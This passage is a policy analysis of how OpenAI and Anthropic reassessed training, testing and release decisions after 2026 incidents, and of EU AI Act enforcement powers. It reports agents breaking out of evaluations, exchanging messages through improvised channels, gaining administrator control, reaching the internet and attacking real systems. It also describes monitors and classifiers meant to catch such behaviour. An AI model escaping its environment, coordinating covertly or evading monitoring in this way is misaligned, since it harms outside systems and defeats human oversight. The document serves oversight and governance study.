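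A company can also test models well without being quick to reopen its decisions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, published in July, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broad evaluations and its work with external testers. In the same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one of those evaluations.

### Which decisions did the companies reopen?

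The table groups providers' main steps by the decision they affected. A pause counts as a mitigation here because it lowers risk while it lasts. A renewed justification would be a new explanation of why the remaining risk is acceptable.

| Decision | Step | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|
| Training | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and holds back its largest run until it has more evidence | Mitigation and new assessment |
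| Training | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October | Mitigation, with an investigation of the cause |
| Internal use | OpenAI withdraws a long-running model from staff, tests it in new ways and restores limited access | Mitigation and new assessment |
| Internal testing | OpenAI quarantines a research model and checks research tasks one by one before they resume | Mitigation and new assessment |
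| Internal testing | Anthropic blocks escape attempts, searches its records and later suspends live internet access | Mitigation and new assessment |
| Release | OpenAI measures how far its production safeguards would have prevented the breach | New assessment |
| Release | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Decision not to proceed |
| Release | Anthropic explains why it considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use | New assessment, and part of a renewed justification |

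### Decisions about training

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, attack them in tests and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones.

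The hold was closer to a renewed decision than the pause was, because OpenAI made further training depend on new evidence of alignment. However, it did not state how much evidence would be enough, so outsiders cannot check whether it met its own standard.

The slowdown was a response to both the Hugging Face breach and Astra, an upcoming model that was not involved in the breach. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached a "Critical" level of cyber capability, the top level in its Preparedness Framework, and began to monitor all use of the model with tools. It confirmed the rating on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. OpenAI tightened its safeguards while still uncertain, which is how a provider should treat a doubtful result under the Code's safety margin.

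OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. If a severe alert comes in, the responsible teams should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

OpenAI soon had to use this system in a real incident. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, an agent in training found a gap in the network settings on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the task. If the alert was in the most severe category, that was far longer than the 30-minute rule allows.

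OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, investigated the cause and added blocks at two independent layers. It later built a central control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This system would have saved little time in September unless someone had also given the order sooner.

On 28 September, three days before the pause ended, OpenAI proposed a more demanding rule in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework for these practices.

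The proposal would require a company to write a safety case explaining why it is safe to continue, which the Code already expects of signatories in a different form. This could be particularly useful after an incident, because before resuming training the company would have to explain why other gaps are unlikely or would do little harm, as well as closing the one it found.

OpenAI described its current process on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Models pass through research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient. These reviews suit a model approaching release, but a released model has no next stage, so its reassessment depends on another trigger, such as an incident.

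### Decisions about internal testing and use

#### A repair that lasted one day

OpenAI first relied on mitigation alone, with poor results. OpenAI's technical report on the breach describes an alert on 27 June about suspicious activity in the research network. Staff traced it to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, which were using a shared software service to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call responders advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

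The same service failed on 4 July. OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it, took it offline and removed the weaknesses it knew about. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had found another way to exchange messages and reach the internet.

The engineers had fixed real faults, but the leaders responsible for the response did not yet understand why the messages between agents mattered. A colleague's team had seen both the messages and forbidden internet access in late May. If OpenAI had combined these observations, it might have asked whether the models would look for another route, not only whether the known routes were closed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats the failure to act on earlier signs as a central finding of the report.

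#### Reopening decisions one by one

After the breach, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the internal research model mainly responsible for it, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI also paused research tasks in which frontier models could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then assessed separately whether each task could resume safely.

Checking each task separately is a reasonable way to reopen many decisions at once, because a task with no network access needs less protection than one in which a model tries to break into software. But these checks can miss risks that arise from several tasks together. The agents in the breach had separate assignments and became more dangerous by pooling their discoveries, so OpenAI also had to examine what the tasks shared.

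OpenAI did this partly by requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. These rules matter because whoever restarts a run is in effect deciding that its risk is acceptable.

A separate case followed the Code's sequence more closely. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI staff tried out a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the evaluations before internal deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. It restored limited access only after making these changes.

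The company therefore restricted the model, reassessed it and changed its safeguards before allowing more use. It also corrected the tests that had missed the problem, which should help with later models. It remains unclear what standard the model had to meet before staff could use it again.

#### Anthropic's wider search

Anthropic's incidents began when misconfigured test environments connected its models to the internet. The models acted as though they were attacking practice targets without internet access. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four models involved were taking tests built by the same outside partner. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts was more than 3,000 times as large as its first review.

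In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic describes a new classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched transcripts of recent evaluations of unreleased models. In tests run inside its own sandbox tools, it found no case of a model breaking out to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find misconfigurations that models had used, but none had led to outside systems being compromised.

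These results support the view that the original fault was mostly specific to the partner's tests, although Anthropic's related mistakes in configuring its own environments are a reason for some caution. In October, Anthropic went further and suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations after finding that models had taken unintended actions on real websites. The suspension greatly reduces the danger to outsiders during testing, but it does not establish how the same models would behave for customers, who may give them internet access.

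### Decisions about released models

#### Did the breach undermine the case for GPT-5.6 Sol?

The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's public account of its tests and safeguards, is dated 9 July, two days before OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face. OpenAI rated Sol's capabilities as "High", one level below Critical, for cyber risks and for biological and chemical risks, and concluded that its safeguards sufficiently minimised these risks.

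The internal research model carried out most of the intrusion, but agents based on Sol reproduced part of the attack and copied some private test data. Those actions alone gave Sol's developers good reason to reconsider the launch decision.

OpenAI's best argument for leaving that decision unchanged is that it ran the tests without filters and other safeguards that customers get, in order to measure the models' full abilities. When it later ran the same type of test with the instructions and software that surround a model in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by more than a factor of 100 in some cases. OpenAI also found that its automatic review system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each tested run.

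This is relevant new evidence about the released product, but it has limits:

- *The reduction is relative.* If agents compromised infrastructure in 30% of runs under the test settings, a hundredfold reduction would leave three such runs in every thousand.
- *Customers do not all use the same protections.* OpenAI recommends automatic review in its programming product, Codex, but a recommendation cannot protect customers who do not follow it.
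- *OpenAI already knew what to look for.* It says that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. But it had used hindsight from the investigation to improve the monitors it used to review such behaviour. A new kind of misbehaviour would be a harder test.

Other findings support a reassessment. OpenAI discovered that agents based on several models, not just the one mainly responsible, had occasionally learned during training to communicate through improvised channels. It had also rewarded models for exploiting their environment in some training tasks. If Sol's training included similar rewards, Sol could have the same problem.

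The circumstances of the breach could also occur outside a laboratory. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents were also more likely to join in when they had more computing power to reason with. OpenAI gave some agents far more computing power than its customers can use, but customers can still give an agent an impossible task. A new determination for Sol would have to consider how often customers do this and what the agent does when it gets stuck.

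It would also have to consider whether Sol still belonged in the same risk tier. In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the highest cyber tier if, for example, it can plan and carry out novel attacks on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Most of the evidence of this ability in the breach came from the research model, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole attack to Sol. But the agents achieved more together than they might have alone, so a tier based only on single-agent tests could underestimate them.

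Together, these findings raise reasonable doubt about at least some justifications OpenAI might have given for accepting Sol's systemic risk. Whether they invalidate the one it gave depends on what it wrote in the Model Report. If OpenAI wrote that Sol would be safe because production safeguards limit it, the new tests may be enough to confirm that the risk is acceptable. If it relied on the model staying within its instructions even without those safeguards, the decision to accept the risk needs a new basis.

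#### New tests without a clear link to the incident

OpenAI published new safety results for Sol with a product update in August. *GPT-5.6 August Updates* explains that OpenAI ran safety evaluations, including those on disallowed content and mental health, at the lowest reasoning settings available to users. This is a sensible way to measure everyday use, but the agents in the breach used unusually high reasoning effort. Good results at the lowest settings therefore provide little evidence about the behaviour that caused the breach.

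The October update for two newer models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), is more relevant because it reports tests of behaviour close to the weaknesses exposed in July. These include whether models obey restrictions, respect automatic review and heed warnings, and how they behave when a search tool is broken. The tests may have helped OpenAI reassess the newer models, but they cannot replace a decision about GPT-5.6 Sol while that model remains available.

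The Code's timetable alone might never require such a decision, so the incident could be the only reason for a full assessment. If OpenAI placed Sol on the EU market on the date of its system card, the first six-monthly update would be due on 9 January 2027. By then, newer models may have replaced Sol among OpenAI's most capable ones, in which case the timetable would no longer apply to it.

#### A model that OpenAI did not release

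OpenAI took a firmer decision in September, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model not yet on the market, over safety concerns. The Science Media Centre responded with *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. The Code requires a provider to hold back a model in this way when it cannot find the risk acceptable and has not reduced it to an acceptable level.

The decision did not stop related models. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists a system card addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, and OpenAI has also introduced GPT-6.1 Sol. This is not necessarily inconsistent, because models in a family can have different abilities and tendencies. But if the concern about Astra came from training that the other models shared, OpenAI would need evidence that they did not have the same problem.

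The shelving shows that OpenAI will delay a product because of poor safety results. It is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would act if it found the same results after launch, because withdrawing a model that customers depend on is harder than holding back a new one.

#### Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic came closer to giving public reasons for its view of the remaining risk. It judged that its models had behaved wrongly but within a narrow scope. The models kept trying to solve their assigned exercises, sometimes tried to stop, did not coordinate with other agents and never tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic therefore considered the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack.

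Anthropic also tested whether the models acted as they did because they believed the targets were simulated. It altered a transcript to make it clearer to the model Mythos 5 that the system was real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions. This result weakens the argument that the model would have stopped if it had known the system was real.

This result does not undermine the argument about ordinary use, which depends on what users ask for. The argument is weaker for security professionals, who do ask models to attack practice systems and are sometimes wrong about which systems are in scope. For those customers, Anthropic would need to rely on other safeguards, such as restrictions on the systems a model can reach. Criminals also ask for cyberattacks, but the main defence against them is the cyber safeguards that Anthropic had removed for its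 tests.

An explanation of this kind could form part of a renewed justification, though an updated Model Report would have to contain much more.

### What did outside investigators examine?

METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, investigated the models' behaviour in the Hugging Face breach, concentrating on how agents used the message board to work together. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that their analysis was 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's. The security company CrowdStrike separately helped validate OpenAI's findings.

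Independent analysis is valuable here because OpenAI had an interest in how people explained the breach. A fault in one software service would need a repair, whereas a tendency to cheat and collaborate without permission could affect several models. Outside experts can check whether the evidence supports the more reassuring explanation, a software fault.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the week from 7 to 13 July. That week included the central events of the intrusion, but it was only a tenth of the 69 days from 12 May, when an agent first left a request for others, to 19 July, when OpenAI discovered suspicious activity. It excluded the sightings in late May, the decision in June to let the evaluation continue, and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own research systems.

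The investigators were therefore well placed to explain what the agents did, but less well placed to judge how OpenAI had responded to earlier warnings. That response matters for the safety margin because a company that repeatedly fails to pass evidence of a problem to its decision-makers should have less confidence in its next decision too. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* draws attention to this sequence of missed signals, which OpenAI acknowledged.

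An incident investigation also has a different purpose from an external evaluation under the Code. METR and Redwood studied models in a test environment, whereas an evaluator involved in a new acceptance decision for Sol would test the version customers use, its safeguards and the assumptions in its Model Report. METR and Redwood's analysis could inform that evaluation but not replace it.

### What can the public see?

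Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* that OpenAI has disclosed six further cases from training and evaluation, including hidden errors and misuse of credentials. Any employee can propose an incident for disclosure, and if colleagues disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. OpenAI also says it investigates failed safeguards whether or not they caused harm, which is important for near misses.

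System cards have also become more informative. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a change log and separate sections on internal deployment and safeguards. Readers can use it to compare versions and see which risks OpenAI tested. OpenAI says in *GPT-5.6 August Update* that it continues to monitor performance after launch and adjusts safeguards as appropriate.

A company may describe new tests in a system card without explaining whether it used them to reconsider its decision under the Code that the model's systemic risk is acceptable. That explanation belongs in the Model Report, which goes to the AI Office, so the report on GPT-5.6 Sol could have been updated without any public sign.

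An outsider may be unable to tell whether a provider carried out a full assessment that confirmed its original decision, recorded a decision that no assessment was necessary, or never considered the question. OpenAI and Anthropic could remove much of this uncertainty without disclosing anything useful to attackers. For each model involved in an incident, they could publish the date of the latest acceptance determination and say whether they considered the incident in making it and whether their reasons for accepting the risk had changed.

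## What can the AI Office do if it disagrees with the provider?

The AI Office can demand a provider's records and run its own tests on the model. The European Commission can also have the model restricted or withdrawn and can fine the provider. The AI Act does not expressly allow either of them to order a new risk assessment, but the Commission can make doing one the easiest way for a provider to keep its model on the market. By early December, the Commission had used only its power to request information in its dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents of 2026.

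Suppose an attack reveals that the filter in the running example stops only 80% of dangerous requests, which puts the estimate at 0.2 serious events a year, above the company's limit of 0.15. The company might repair the filter and keep the model available without making a new determination. Or it might make a new determination based on just 50 attempts to get past the repaired filter, and the AI Office might find that evidence unconvincing.

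### Which powers apply, and on what conditions?

The Commission has been able to use the following powers since 2 August 2026.

| Power | Condition | Use in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Request documents or information (Article 91) | The provider drew up the documents under Article 53 or 55, or the Commission needs the information to assess compliance | Ask for the filter tests and the reasons for not reassessing |
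| Evaluate the model (Article 92) | The Office has consulted the AI Board, and either the answers under Article 91 are insufficient or the Office is investigating a systemic risk at EU level | Test the repaired filter |
| Request compliance (Article 93(1)(a)) | Necessary and appropriate, and only for duties in Articles 53 and 54 | None, because the duty to assess systemic risk is in Article 55 |
| Request mitigation (Article 93(1)(b)) | Necessary and appropriate, and an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level | Ask for a stronger filter |
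| Request restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93(1)(c)) | Necessary and appropriate | Limit the model to vetted users |
| Impose a fine (Article 101) | The provider intentionally or negligently infringed the Act, failed to answer a request properly, ignored a requested measure or refused access for an evaluation | Fine the company for not assessing the risk |

#### Asking for the provider's reasons

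A request for information under Article 91 must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. The Scientific Panel can also prompt a request if it needs the information for its own work.

This power is useful when a provider has missed a reassessment, because most of the evidence is in the provider's own records. The Office could ask when the company learned that the filter stopped only 80% of dangerous requests, who decided to keep the model available, and what they wrote down at the time. A truthful answer would reveal if nobody had considered a reassessment. If staff wrote their reasons after the Office's request arrived but claimed to have recorded them when they made the decision, the company would risk a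 fine for misleading the Commission.

If a provider does not answer, the Commission can send a further request and then fine the provider for failing to respond, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

#### Testing the model

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk without first requesting information, for example after an alert from the Scientific Panel. To evaluate a model for compliance, the Office must first find that the information it has requested is insufficient.

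The Commission set out the details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Depending on the purpose of the evaluation, the Commission can ask for the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure it runs on, and all the access the provider's employees have. This access matters after an incident because an ordinary customer account would let the Office test the repaired filter, but not study the version that failed or see what the model can do without a filter.

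The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging of the tests where this is necessary to protect the evaluation. Otherwise, the provider could see which requests the evaluators tried and train its filter to block them.

Suppose the evaluators make 500 attempts to get past the repaired filter, and it stops 400. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from about 76% to 83%, entirely below the 85% that the company needs. The Office would then have strong evidence that the new determination was wrong by the company's own standard. It would still have to explain why this amounts to a serious concern about systemic risk, since the company's limit is not a legal one. But the company would find it hard to argue that a level of risk it had itself called unacceptable was not a serious concern.

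#### Restricting the model

As published by the European Commission, Article 93 requires an earlier evaluation only for requests for mitigation. The Commission could therefore ask a provider to withdraw a model without evaluating it first, but it would have to evaluate the model before asking for a mitigation such as a better filter. In practice, it would probably need good evidence for a withdrawal too, because a withdrawal is hardly "necessary" if a smaller step would do.

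A request under Article 93 is stronger than the word "request" suggests. A provider that does not comply may face a fine, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on how the law can interrupt AI agents.

In urgent cases, the implementing regulation also allows the Commission to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the evidence suggests at first sight that the provider has infringed the Act. The Commission could more easily justify such an order if attackers had completely defeated the filter than if the filter still stopped 80% of dangerous requests.

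A provider might challenge the interim order in court by arguing that the Commission had given itself a new power. Articles 92 and 101 of the Act authorise the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and proceedings, and neither mentions interim measures. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model and that an interim order only lets it do so sooner. The provider's argument would be stronger against an order that went beyond the measures listed in Article 93.

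#### Imposing a fine

Under Article 101, a fine can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. It must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement when setting the fine, so a long delay in reassessing a model could make the fine larger. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

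The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine. If the conduct continues, the five years start only when the conduct ends. Each request for information restarts the period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court. If failing to reassess is a continuing infringement, a provider cannot escape a fine by not reassessing for five years.

### Can the Commission order a new assessment?

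The Commission probably cannot order a provider to repeat its assessment. Article 93(1)(a) lets it request compliance only with Articles 53 and 54. A new assessment is also hard to describe as a mitigation measure, because Article 55 requires providers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks as separate tasks, and testing a filter again does not by itself make the model safer.

The Commission could argue from *effet utile* that its power to remove a model from the market should include the milder power to require a new assessment. This argument has some force, but lawmakers specified in Article 93 which duties and measures the Commission may enforce by request. A court would be cautious about extending that list because providers can be fined for not complying.

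The Commission can get close to the same result in other ways:

- *It can restrict the model and state what would change its mind.* For example, it could limit the model to vetted users until the company shows that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company could refuse to reassess, but it would then have to live with the restriction.
- *It can accept a binding commitment.* During a structured dialogue, a provider may offer to implement mitigation measures, and the Commission can make that offer binding. The company could offer to strengthen its filter and prove that it works. A promise to repeat the full assessment fits the wording less well, although the company would have little reason to contest a promise it had made itself.
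- *It can investigate the risk itself.* An evaluation by the AI Office would not replace the provider's determination, but it could answer the same question about the filter.
- *It can fine the provider for not assessing the risk.* This punishes the failure and gives the company a strong incentive to correct it, without an order to do so.

Even after a provider reassesses its model in exchange for an end to the proceedings, the Commission can reopen them if, for example, the provider breaks a binding commitment, the Commission relied on misleading information, or the model's systemic risks change significantly.

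### How would a missed reassessment breach Article 55?

The Commission can fine a provider for infringing the Act, but not merely for breaking a commitment in a voluntary code. To fine a provider for missing the reassessment, it would have to show that the omission breached the provider's duty under Article 55(1)(b) to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those from the model's use.

The Act does not say when a provider must reassess a model. But recital 114, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, says providers should continuously assess and mitigate systemic risks. Recitals do not create duties of their own, but courts use them to interpret a law, so this one makes it difficult to argue that an assessment before launch is always enough.

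In the example, the Commission could argue that the company's original assessment assumed a filter that stops 90% of dangerous requests, that the attack showed this assumption was wrong, and that the company kept offering the model without assessing the actual risk. The Commission could then use the Code as evidence of how a careful provider acts after such an incident. The company's Model Report would be even more useful. If the company had written in it that its justification would fail if a real attack bypassed the filter, and then did nothing after one did, it could hardly deny that it was at least negligent.

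The Commission could make the same argument against a provider that never signed the Code, but it could not rely on a promise to reassess or a Model Report under the Code. It would have to compare the provider's actions with the procedure the provider had described as its alternative to the Code.

A company that had tested and repaired its filter could answer that it had assessed the risk, though not by the Code's full procedure. This defence is reasonable if the company can show that the fault was confined to the filter and that the rest of its justification still held. It is much weaker if the company repaired the filter without considering whether the model was still safe enough to offer.

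The case is harder for the Commission if the provider has made a new determination that the Office finds unconvincing. Article 55 does not set an acceptable level of risk, so disagreement about that level does not prove an infringement. The Commission would have a stronger case if it identified specific flaws in the assessment. For instance, fifty attempts are too few to show that the filter meets the company's own limit, and they might also fall short of the state-of-the-art testing that Article 55(1)(a) requires.

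Signing the Code can also affect the size of a fine, because the Commission must take a provider's commitments under it into account. A signatory that followed most of the Code in good faith might expect some leniency, but one that ignored the commitment at issue has much less reason to expect it.

### What did the Commission do in 2026?

#### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, about three weeks after gaining its powers. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

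Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models from theft by people or AI. It also asked how much access developers give external evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of their models after release. The Commission did not send these questions to every provider, because it had already been in close contact with some.

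The answers on monitoring could be particularly useful after a later incident. If a company had told the Commission in September that it watched closely for attempts to bypass its filter, it would have to explain in November why it had missed one.

#### Questions about the incidents

On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after several cyberattacks by out-of-control AI systems. Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. Virkkunen said that some Chinese companies had also received requests, according to InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026).

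In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more. Uuk summarises a report by the news outlet Rapporteur, according to which the questions covered:

- how many incidents there had been;
- where they had affected the EU;
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response;
- reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

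As far as is publicly known, the Commission has not directly asked the companies whether they reconsidered their acceptance decisions. Its question about risk assessment came closest, but a company could answer it by describing new tests and monitoring, without saying whether it had decided again whether the risk from any released model was acceptable.

#### Reports of formal investigations

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays that the Commission might open them in December or leave the decision until January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. No further step was public by 6 December.

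Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument concerns how the companies assessed risk before or during the tests, and it could fail because of the research exemption. Even if it did, the Commission could still pursue the question of whether the companies should have reassessed their released models afterwards, which depends much less on the exemption.

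Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can request information, evaluate a model or request a restriction without first opening formal proceedings. Formal proceedings are a step towards a possible fine, so their absence does not show that the Commission is satisfied with a provider's decision.

### Can the Office check what providers tell it?

The AI Office receives far more information than the public, but most of it comes from the companies it supervises. In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain object that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about things like computing power and evaluation results. They also call on the Commission to follow its requests for information by using its stronger powers, which include fining providers and removing models from the market.

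More documentation would not necessarily help. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) distinguishes how well a provider documents its work from whether outsiders can check it independently. In the running example, the Office would learn more from 500 attempts by someone outside the company to get past the repaired filter than from fifty pages the company wrote about it.

Those tests need skilled people. The evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism within Europe of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Virkkunen said that some models had become so powerful that they were increasingly hard to evaluate. The shortage matters more because outsiders can do little of the checking. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) concludes that,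 with so little public information, supervision falls almost entirely to the AI Office and national authorities.

#### Making decisions visible

Martino Lena proposes that the Office publish a taxonomy of the points in a model's life where providers have to make value judgements. Providers would state what they decided at each point and why. The Office could compare their answers but would not tell them what to decide.

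One of those points could be whether an incident reopens the acceptance decision. A provider would then have to answer even if it had decided against a reassessment, though the answer would still be its own account.

#### Putting evaluators inside companies

Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier AI companies. A related idea is embedded evaluation, in which independent evaluators have employee-like access to a company's internal models, staff and documents for an extended period. The AI Office plans an online workshop on this approach in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*.

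An embedded evaluator could notice things that a later request for documents might miss. If engineers at the company warned in June that the filter was failing and managers first discussed it in August, the evaluator might know about both the warning and the discussion. That would help the Office judge whether the company had reasonable grounds for a reassessment earlier than it admitted.

Much of this access currently depends on the companies. According to Martino Lena, Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded outside evaluators.

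#### Objections to closer checks

The AI Office probably could not require a company to host evaluators permanently. Article 92 provides for access to a model for an evaluation, and the access must be appropriate to the evaluation's purpose. It does not expressly provide for permanent supervision of staff and internal discussions. The research exemption could cause further disputes if the evaluators mainly observed models the company had not released.

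Confidentiality is also a serious concern, because anyone with access to a model's weights or known weaknesses could leak them. Two rules lower this risk but cannot remove it. The implementing regulation requires the Commission's experts to protect sensitive information and maintain suitable security. If a company under investigation asks to see the Commission's file, the Commission can also limit access to confidential documents to named outside lawyers and experts.

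Strict confidentiality can also make the evaluators less useful, because the public would learn little from a report if the provider could remove any embarrassing finding. The AI Office has therefore asked on what grounds a provider might delay or redact a report, and whether the report should state if the missing material affects its conclusions.

Finding independent experts is also difficult. When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. That is sensible, but many of the people best able to test frontier models may have gained their experience by working for those providers. An evaluator who spends a year working for one provider could become harder to appoint for an official evaluation of any provider's model.

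Evaluators also take up the time of a company's safety staff, who may be busy investigating the incident. For a small provider, permanent evaluators could be out of proportion to the risk. Bringing them in for a fixed period after a serious incident could limit the burden. During that period, they would have access to the incident records, the old and new safeguards, and the people deciding whether to keep the model available. The AI Office's options for its workshop include fixed-term, periodic and continuous access.
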